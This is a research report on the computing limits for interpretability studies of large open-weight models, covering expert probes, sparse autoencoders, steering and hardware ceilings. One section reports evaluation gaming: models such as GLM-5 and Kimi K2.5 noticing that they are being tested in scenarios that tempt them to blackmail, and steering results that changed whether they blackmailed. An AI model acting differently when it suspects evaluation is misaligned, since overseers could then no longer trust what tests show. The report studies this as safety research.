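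Part of the trend may also come from how they measured it, because they reported the best expert in the whole model for each concept. With even routing, each probe would have only about 78 test tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has over 6,000 experts, and about 310 in Mixtral, which has 256. Sparser routing therefore gives more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens for each, and both make it more likely that some expert scores well by luck. A probe can also score well because the router has already sorted the tokens. If 95% of the tokens sent to an expert have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.97 on the measure they used, where 1 is perfect.

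Their second experiment avoids the problem of picking the best expert. They showed a language model the 20 passages in which an expert added most to the residual stream and asked it for a one-sentence label. Another run of the same model then used only the label to distinguish passages where that expert was active from passages where other experts were. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. This supports the link with sparse routing, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much besides sparsity.

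They also checked whether the labels predict what experts do in new text. For 30 OLMoE experts, they had test sentences written from the label alone. In one of these, "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should act at "the" and promote "room". The labelled expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

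### Do experts have one job or many?

Lasy and colleagues found something different when they studied what makes the router choose an expert. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with one subject would have all 20 in the same group. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random sorting. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject.

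Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for this. First, an expert can handle unrelated subjects with little confusion because those subjects rarely occur together. Second, training rewards routers for spreading tokens evenly over the experts. If a small training batch is mostly legal text, for example, the router has to send it to many experts, including ones that also do other work.

The two results can both be right, because Herbst and colleagues label an expert from the passages where it contributes most, while Lasy and colleagues study every token the router sends it. An expert could have one conspicuous function and also receive many tokens to which it adds little. Zhuo and colleagues measured this difference between selection and contribution in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30, the router gives its top-ranked expert 23% of the weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplies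 51% of the expert contributions. The smallest contributor of the eight supplies 0.5%, although the lowest router weight averages 7.4%.

They found that most experts dominate features with a few common themes, such as geography and weather. Experts overlapped little, and about 40% of the pairs in a layer shared no dominated feature. This is closer to Herbst and colleagues' account, although "geography and weather" is a broader job than closing a bracket. Anyone using these labels on a large model would do better to describe experts by what they contribute than by how often the router selects them.

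### Can the trend reach Kimi K3?

Lasy and colleagues' argument gives one reason to expect clearer experts in K3. They argue that a layer has to handle far more narrow subjects than it has experts, so each expert must cover several. With 896 experts, each would have fewer subjects to cover. But a larger model probably also distinguishes more subjects, and each K3 expert has room for more of them because it has about 33 million weights, seven times as many as an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

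The method tested in *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) may work less well in K3 for another reason. Bistras and Johnson gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of 512 features, and used only the dictionaries of the eight experts that the router had chosen. After 10 million tokens of training, the dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert for every text, the figure fell to 38.7%. With the same number of features organized by the router's ranking instead of by expert, it was 48.1%.

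As they point out, some of that advantage comes from the experts' dimensions. Each Gemma expert has 704 neurons and writes a vector of 2,816 numbers, so knowing which expert ran narrows the output to at most a quarter of the possible dimensions. K3's experts have 3,072 neurons for a vector of 3,584 numbers, or 86% of the dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows the output much less. Each dictionary for K3 would also need about 35 million tokens of training text, instead of 10 million, to get as many examples. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tested whether people can interpret their features.

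The trend justifies looking for interpretable experts in K3, but not assuming that they exist. K2.5 would be a better model to test it on than K3, because it fits on one H200 node and its routing is nearly as sparse. Repeating the 58-concept test with about 310 tokens per expert would take around 870,000 tokens, or about a minute of running time at Goodfire's speed. Most of the work would be writing hooks that capture the neurons of individual experts across eight GPUs, and training over a million probes at each value of $k$.

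### A behaviour missing from smaller models

A stand-in is no use if it lacks the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it notices that it is being tested, appears to be such a case. In early 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found signs of it in GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their scenarios tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by giving it the chance to blackmail someone. GLM-5 has 744 billion total parameters, of which 40 billion are active, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*.

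Kimi K2.5 wrote in about a quarter of its runs that it might be in an evaluation, but it chose blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. It was thus aware of the test without clearly changing its behaviour in response. Read and colleagues did not find this pattern in smaller models, so a group that could run only those models could not have studied it.

K3 shows a similar gap. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports signs of evaluation awareness in 29% of K3's runs on a biology safety benchmark, and in 26% when the prompt mentioned how the answers would be graded. Both rates were nearly eight times as high as those of any other model in the comparison.

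Size alone does not explain these differences. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes tests in which Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, rated evaluation awareness at 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is the largest of the three but scored lowest, so one very large model can be a poor stand-in for another. Training matters too, and it changes along with size even within one developer's series. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Z.ai roughly doubled the parameter count from 355 billion and increased the training text from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens.

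Smaller models may also recognize tests without stating this in their output. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B that could separate test prompts from prompts taken from real use. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) lists three other studies from 2025 that observed the phenomenon in open-weight models.

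Whether a model mentions being tested depends heavily on the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned it. Even capable models stopped mentioning it when the prompt no longer included instructions about their own thinking. A small model's silence about a test is therefore weak evidence that it has not noticed one.

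This makes the 70-billion-parameter Llama a sensible model to use when developing a probe for evaluation awareness. Studying whether a model acts on that awareness requires a model that seems to do so, such as GLM-5.

### Searching in a small model and confirming in the large one

Small models are still better for exploratory work, because a researcher can try many ideas that turn out to be wrong. Bistras and Johnson's comparison used 24 training runs, with three random seeds for every layout, so it could separate the benefit of knowing the expert from the effects of random variation and dictionary size. On a model that fits on one GPU, a student can patch every layer and token, repeat the test with other prompts, and debug the code without paying for idle nodes.

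A good project would start with the large model's text output, which can be studied without access to activations. If K2.5 shows the behaviour of interest through an API and the small model does not, searching the small model will not find the cause. If both show it, the researcher can run the full set of experiments on the small model and then write down a prediction that an experiment on K2.5 could prove wrong, such as "Patching the last token of the statement between 30% and 50% of the way through the layers will recover at least half of the difference between the answers."

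The researcher can reuse the method on the large model, but not the old vector, because it has the wrong number of dimensions. The researcher therefore runs the same contrasting prompts through K2.5 and computes a new direction there. It makes sense to start with a probe, which needs only one pass over the texts. With offloading, a single GPU can complete that pass in about five minutes even for K3, not counting loading and debugging.

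The researcher then patches the large model at a few places instead of all of them. On K2 Thinking, testing 30 places in each of a thousand 100-token prompts takes under four minutes, while testing every layer and token takes 12 hours. Some of the 30 should be places where the small model showed no effect. Otherwise, the researcher could not tell whether the mechanism is in the predicted layers or spread through the whole model. If the prediction fails, searching every fifth layer can show whether the mechanism is absent or at a different depth.

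Steering needs the most care. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes a follow-up in which the institute's researchers tried to suppress GLM-5's awareness of being tested. For comparison, they also steered it with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf, and the vector from that pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the intended one. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom", but when steered towards "top" it often said that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail.

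A researcher who had tried only the intended vector would have taken the change in blackmail as proof that awareness of the test caused it. A confirming experiment therefore needs perhaps 20 unrelated vectors of the same strength, and the intended vector must have a clearly larger effect than nearly all of them. The large model then has to generate many times more answers, so it makes sense to choose the layer and a rough range of strengths on the small model first. The researcher still has to test the unrelated vectors on the large model, because their effects on a small one may be quite different.

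## How far the practical ceiling lies below the open-weight frontier

A researcher who finds a mechanism in a small model needs to confirm it on a larger model that the group can run. The practical ceiling is the most capable model on which a group can carry out a particular kind of analysis. It depends on the method as well as the hardware. For example, one GPU and a large disk are enough to collect activations for a probe on Kimi K3, but not to steer K3 while it generates hundreds of long answers.

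### Two measures of the gap

Let $s(x)$ be the score of an open-weight model $x$ on some index of capability. With hardware $h$ and method $m$, the ceiling at date $t$ is

$$C(h,m,t) = \max\{\, s(x) : x \text{ is out by } t \text{ and } h \text{ can run } m \text{ on } x \,\}.$$

The open-weight frontier, $F(t)$, is the highest score of any open-weight model by date $t$. The gap in points is $F - C$. The lag is the time since an open-weight model first scored above $C$, or zero if none has.

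A lag in months and a gap in points can give different impressions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies a similar lag measure to open and closed models. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore go with a large gap in points if the leading models have just improved sharply, and a long lag can go with a small gap if the frontier has not moved for a while.

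### What published papers have studied

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made the most systematic count of the models used in interpretability papers. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of the field, then dropped surveys, papers without experiments, work from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest open-weight model used and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored under 40%.

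They also found that in 2019–2020 the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The count may overstate how common small models were, because a survey cites the papers its authors find instructive, and many of those are about GPT-2. Some models, mostly relatives of Google's early BERT, had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave them the score of the nearest model in size. This probably changed the headline figure little, since small models of that period scored close to chance, but it makes the decimal place in 60.6% meaningless. Relying on MMLU alone is a bigger problem, because it can't separate two weak models that both guess, and it tests knowledge more than reasoning. The size comparison avoids these scoring problems but uses the same sample.

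No newer count seems to exist. The closest is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers highly cited papers that mentioned any of eight families of open models. Among them, 258 papers from 2019–2024 needed access to the weights. Of the 258, about 27% examined the model's internals, 67% fine-tuned the model, and nearly 90% had academic authors. Researchers who used closed models almost always just prompted them.

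Most of the models in CSET's sample have 7 to 70 billion parameters. That is weak evidence about what researchers prefer, because Miller and colleagues picked the eight model families partly by download counts, and people mostly download models they can run. The families include GPT-2 and Llama 2 but none from DeepSeek or Moonshot. The figures do show that interpretability is a fairly common reason for needing weights.

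Scientists in other fields also use small models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025) traced the use of AI models across half a million papers in all sciences. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times as large as the average model developers built. By 2024 the average adopted model was 6.9 times smaller than the average one built, and nearly three quarters of adopted models had under a billion parameters. Many of those were image models that run on almost any GPU, so a lack of memory cannot be the only reason scientists use small, old models.

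### Sixteen studies from 2026

Repeating the 2024 count would take fairly little work. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 across three venues, few enough for a person to read. A language model could also do most of the reading. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used one to extract the type and number of GPUs from 13,921 papers, and its results matched those of human readers well (an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Extracting the name of the largest model should be no harder.

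Until someone does this, a small sample can give a rough idea. The 16 studies in the next table all recorded or changed activations in open-weight models. They cover truth probes, SAEs, mixtures of experts, quantization, steering and research tools. Two of them have not come up earlier in this report. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) traces circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) in six models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. *LASA* (2026), on safety across languages, compares activations in Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

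| Largest model, by total parameters | Studies |
|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | Makarov; Duan; *Architecture, Not Scale*; Khatri; Koriagin and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Bhandari and Wade |
| 10 to 50 billion | Gupta and colleagues; Lasy and colleagues; Bistras and Johnson; Zhuo and colleagues; *LASA* |
| 50 to 100 billion | Desai and colleagues; Pettyjohn and colleagues; Wu and Wei |
| Over 100 billion | Read and colleagues |

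The median lies between 12 and 21 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has about 60 times as many. Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran their software on Llama 3.1 405B, but for only eight training steps. The one study in the bottom row, on GLM-5, came from the UK AI Security Institute.

This is a convenience sample, so it is only an illustration. Several of the studies examine mixtures of experts or the effects of size, so they have a reason to use larger models than usual. The quantization studies have a reason to use smaller ones, because they need an uncompressed original for comparison.

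### How many GPUs researchers have

A typical academic project uses about four GPUs, according to an April 2024 survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Respondents could use these GPUs for days at a time and rarely rented cloud machines. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) gives the same number, probably from the same survey, and adds that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

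*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on large pretrained models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous clusters. Reported GPU counts tend to be somewhat low. When Hao and colleagues asked researchers how many GPUs they had used, the number was higher than the one in the paper in 46% of the cases they could check.

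Chen and colleagues looked at papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two, 52% used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. Nearly nine in ten therefore used no more GPUs than a single eight-GPU node holds. These researchers have better hardware than they used to, but not many more GPUs. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reported that 62% of respondents had access to fewer than eight.

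The type of GPU matters as much as the number, since memory per GPU ranges from 24 GB on the RTX 3090, a gaming card popular in universities, to 288 GB on a B300. A workshop report for the NSF, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), estimated that running or fine-tuning an existing model typically takes four to eight H100s, but noted that most universities had the older A100. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers mention each chip. The A100 still leads with 15,327 mentions, ahead of the H100 and H200 with 9,823. The B300 is the only NVIDIA GPU with enough memory for a single eight-GPU node to hold K3, and the generation it belongs to has 902 mentions.

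Public clusters could make up the difference, but access to them is uneven too. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023.

### The ceiling for probes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table from late May 2026, which covers both large and small open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 has the highest open-weight score, 151.6. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight points apart.

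The next table shows the ceiling for probes at the end of that month. A model counts as fitting if the GPUs can hold its weights with room to spare, either at its released precision or at 8 bits, since an 8-bit copy is a good substitute for most purposes. Offloading could raise the ceiling for a probe that needs only one pass over short texts, so these figures apply to groups that want to run the model at full speed. Four GPUs have a separate row because a typical academic project uses that many.

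| Hardware | Most capable model | Released | Score | Points below frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 80 GB GPU | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.9 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Four 80 GB GPUs | Qwen3-235B-A22B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Node of eight H100s | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 146.1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Node of eight H200s | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 0 | 0 |
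| NDIF, as listed | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | under 142.2 | over 9.4 | at least 12 |
| Several nodes of a public cluster | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Funded company | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 0 | 0 |

Going from one 80 GB GPU to eight raised the ceiling by only 1.2 points, because Alibaba's small model was nearly as good as its large one. Moving from eight H100s to eight H200s added 5.5 points and closed the gap to the open-weight frontier. A 4-bit copy of GLM-5 would also fit on the H100 node, but it would raise the ceiling there by only half a point even if rounding the weights didn't make the model worse.

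NDIF's row reflects the models the service listed, not what its hardware could hold. The 142.2 in the table is the score for DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, and the January version presumably scores lower. A researcher with one good GPU could therefore study a more capable model than NDIF listed, but not one with R1's size or number of experts.

These scores are imprecise. Epoch's ranges for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen (141 to 151) and K2.6 (148 to 159) overlap. Both Qwen3.5 scores are for the versions Alibaba hosts, which may differ slightly from the downloadable ones. The lag is also very sensitive to small differences in score. The open-weight frontier rose by less than a point between July and December 2025, so the 0.9 points between the first two rows correspond to four months.

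An overall index also doesn't show differences between skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3, not a Kimi model, as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. It was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in that area, while open-weight models averaged four months behind on the general index. A group that studies hacking ability may therefore have a different ceiling from one that studies lying, even with the same GPUs.

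Public benchmarks may also overstate some models' abilities more than others'. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Small open-weight models may have gained more than large ones from training on benchmark-like questions, which would mean the gaps in the table are also too small, but nobody seems to have tested this.

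### What changed after May

Kimi K3 came out in July and its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* now ranks K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among the large open-weight models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. K3.1 Pro needs two H200 nodes, so a single H200 node is no longer enough to reach the frontier.

The practical ceiling may not be far below the open-weight frontier. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 285 billion parameters, and if V4.1 Flash is about the same size, its weights take about 285 GB at 8 bits. They would fit on four H100s with little room to spare, or easily on eight. Research on such a node would lag the frontier by about one month if K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to outscore V4.1 Flash, or by about four months if K3 had already scored higher in July.

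One candidate for a single GPU is Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model that takes 54 GB at 16 bits. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it as the basis of a fine-tuned version from November. Another option is a 4-bit copy of a mid-sized model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL at the top of that class. Models in this range take 20 to 75 GB at 4 bits, so the largest would leave almost no room for anything else on an 80 GB GPU.

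Older scores from Artificial Analysis can't fill in the missing point gaps because they come from different versions of its Intelligence Index. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave K2.6 a score of 54 on version 4.0 in April, while GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 in June. Comparing the two scores directly would suggest that open-weight models had got worse. The firm's *Comparison of Models* now uses version 5.0.1, which has a different set of tests.

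### The ceiling for sparse autoencoders

To use an SAE, a researcher needs the model and either a published SAE or the means to train one. The rows below use the same hardware, date and index as the probe table.

| Hardware | Most capable model | What the group can do | Points below frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 80 GB GPU | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Use Alibaba's SAEs or train one for a layer | 6.7 | 10 |
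| Node of eight H100s | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Train an SAE for one layer | 5.5 | 6 |
| Node of eight H200s | Kimi K2.6 | Train an SAE for one layer | 0 | 0 |
| NDIF, as listed | DeepSeek R1 | Use Goodfire's two SAEs | over 9.4 | at least 12 |
| Several nodes of a public cluster | Kimi K2.6 | Train SAEs for a few layers | 0 | 0 |
| Funded company | Kimi K2.6 | Train SAEs for several layers | 0 | 0 |

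The gaps are almost the same as for probes, but even one layer takes a great deal of work. The entries for K2.6 hold only if a group can match the speed Goodfire reached on K2 Thinking, which is equally large and still took 60 node-hours for one layer. If the ceiling is the most capable model on which an outsider has shown that this works, it is K2 Thinking, which scores 145.6. That puts Goodfire, a funded company, six points and ten months behind the frontier. For probes, the equivalent is Kimi K2.5, on which the developers of vLLM-Lens ran lie detectors. It was 3.4 points behind, and newer models had passed it only that April.

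A group that needs SAEs for every layer is much worse off. The public suites described above cover small and mid-sized models, and the largest model in Alibaba's suite has 35 billion parameters. Training a full set for K2.6 would take far more storage and compute than most groups can get. The practical ceiling for this kind of study is about 145 points, whether a group has one GPU or a hundred. It will rise only when someone publishes SAEs for a more capable model.

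Labelling the features also costs money. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) says that researchers often pay for a commercial model to write and check the descriptions, and that the total cost is a barrier for academics. At one cent per feature, labelling the 458,752 features of an SAE for one layer of K2.6 would cost about $4,600, several times the cost of collecting the activations at Hyperstack's spot rate.

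Even a group that has the resources for all this has little assurance that the SAE will work well. Barez and colleagues list failures such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. A researcher has to train the SAE at least twice to check whether its features depend on the seed, which is a reason to choose a smaller model than the hardware allows.

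### Why researchers work below their own ceiling

The models in published papers are smaller than those at the frontier partly because research groups can't run the largest models, and partly because they choose models smaller than they could run. For many papers, the gap between what a group could run and what it chose is large. Seven of the 16 studies above used no model over 10 billion parameters, yet a single H100 can hold a model with 35 billion.

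Hardware explains some of this. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16 bits, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card, but a 35-billion-parameter model does not fit even at 8 bits. A model that only just fits is also awkward to study, because gradient attribution needs spare memory, a student may share the GPU with others, and a comparison with 24 training runs, like Bistras and Johnson's, takes 24 times as long as one run. But gaming cards can't be the whole explanation, because in *$100K or 100 Days* about 50% more respondents had data-centre GPUs than had desktop or workstation ones.

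Engineering limits research most when moving from one node to several, because hooks may then capture only partial vectors or nothing. Universities have little reason to pay for that work, and only 1.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified were about toolkits or infrastructure. Some of the software now exists, though, so engineering explains less of the gap than it did in 2024.

Out of habit, people keep using models that were small even when they were new. One online textbook's *Model Selection Guide* recommends GPT-2 Small for beginners because it is fast and has many tutorials, and for SAE research because trained SAEs already exist. For "serious research" it suggests Pythia models of 410 million or 1 billion parameters. This advice is sensible for each reader, but it is self-reinforcing because researchers train SAEs for the models they already use, and new students then choose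 the models that have SAEs. In the German trial of NDIF's software, users mostly chose smaller models than the largest one on offer, which fits this explanation.

A small model can also be the right choice scientifically. Studying how circuits form requires checkpoints saved throughout training, which Pythia provides and K3 does not. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons why models above 70 billion parameters are harder to explain in detail. The number of ways components in different layers can combine grows quickly with size. Larger models may pack more features into each activation, making them harder for an SAE to separate. Each output may also depend on more attention heads, each contributing less. More GPUs would speed up the search for an explanation, but the explanation would still be just as complicated.

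*Architecture, Not Scale* disputes part of this. Across its six models, attention type predicted circuit compactness better than parameter count did. Models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, concentrated a task in one or two heads, while models with ordinary attention used many more for the same tasks. If this holds at larger sizes, researchers may be avoiding large models that are easier to explain than they expect. The largest of the six has 7 billion parameters, though, so the paper shows only that size is not decisive among small models.

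Researchers have little career incentive to use bigger models. Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Trišović and colleagues found a somewhat clearer pattern for model size across the sciences, where papers using a model ten times as large had 1.2 times as many citations. Both findings are correlations, and well-known groups tend to have more GPUs as well as more readers. These results give a student no strong reason to spend a month debugging on 16 GPUs rather than a month running experiments on one.

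Habit and deliberate choice therefore seem to explain most of the gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and the best one that fits on a data-centre GPU. They cannot explain why so few people work on trillion-parameter models, because some researchers clearly want to. Herbst and colleagues, for example, left out DeepSeek-V3 only because they lacked the memory and compute.

### Is compute still the obstacle?

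There is a reasonable case that compute is no longer the main limit on outside interpretability research into the largest open-weight models. Running three lie detectors on Kimi K2.5 with vLLM-Lens costs about $2.40 in GPU time at spot prices, the software is free, and one H200 node can hold the model. In a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took up. Academic and industry respondents reported similar uses of compute and similar concerns about it.

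The survey is less relevant than it looks, because it covers all kinds of AI research. Someone with enough GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model they work on will truthfully answer that compute is not the problem, but this does not show what they would study with 16 H200s. "Talent" may also include engineers who know how to run a model across several nodes, and hiring them takes money, just as renting GPUs does.

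The best evidence against the claim is the resources of the groups that did the work. Goodfire, which worked on K2 Thinking, is a funded company. The UK AI Security Institute, which built vLLM-Lens and studied GLM-5, is a government body that could use Isambard-AI. None of the university studies described above carried out a full activation-level analysis of a model that large, though Pettyjohn and colleagues came closest with a brief trial run on Llama 3.1 405B.

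The two sides are partly talking about different costs. The $2.40 covers one run of finished code on a model that is already loaded. Goodfire and the institute also had large machines available while they wrote the code, fixed bugs and discarded wrong results. A university group can now skip much of that work on K2.5, but not on K3, which none of the public tools lists as supported. So compute is no longer the main obstacle to repeating a known kind of probe experiment on a supported model. It is still an obstacle to anything new, because development takes many failed runs and most academics would have to rent or apply for a large enough node.

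Papers published by mid-2027 will provide a better test, since vLLM-Lens came out in April 2026 and a university project takes several months to appear as a paper. If academic groups are regularly publishing probe studies of trillion-parameter models by then, missing software was the main problem. If these studies still come only from companies and government institutes, access to hardware probably matters more than its hourly price suggests.

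### Larger models, and better small ones

Open-weight models keep growing, which widens the gap between the practical ceiling and the frontier. Moonshot's largest model went from 1 trillion parameters in January 2026 to 2.8 trillion in July. But every few months, a more capable model fits in the same amount of memory, which raises the ceiling.

The second trend is visible on a single H100. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on one (quoted in Willison, 2025). It scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. By February 2026, the same GPU could hold Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which scores 144.9. That is 2.7 points more than the May 2025 version of R1, which has 19 times as many parameters. It is also within a point of K2 Thinking, which has nearly 30 times as many parameters and was then less than four months old.

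Whether the gap is closing depends on when one looks:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best on one 80 GB GPU | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, 145.8 | gpt-oss-120b, 140.8 | 5.0 |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 144.9 | 3.3 |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 144.9 | 6.7 |

Three dates are too few to show a trend. The last figure may be too high because Epoch had no score yet for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which also fits on one GPU. The gap seems to widen whenever a new very large model appears and shrink when a good small one follows.

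How much this matters depends on the research question. Studying how a model represents a multi-step plan requires a model that can plan, and researchers can often wait half a year for one that fits on their hardware. Better small models help them even if the frontier advances just as fast. But checking whether K3.1 Pro behaves differently when it detects a test requires studying K3.1 Pro itself, while people are still using it. A small model that reaches the same score next spring will have been trained differently, and by then Moonshot will probably have released another model.
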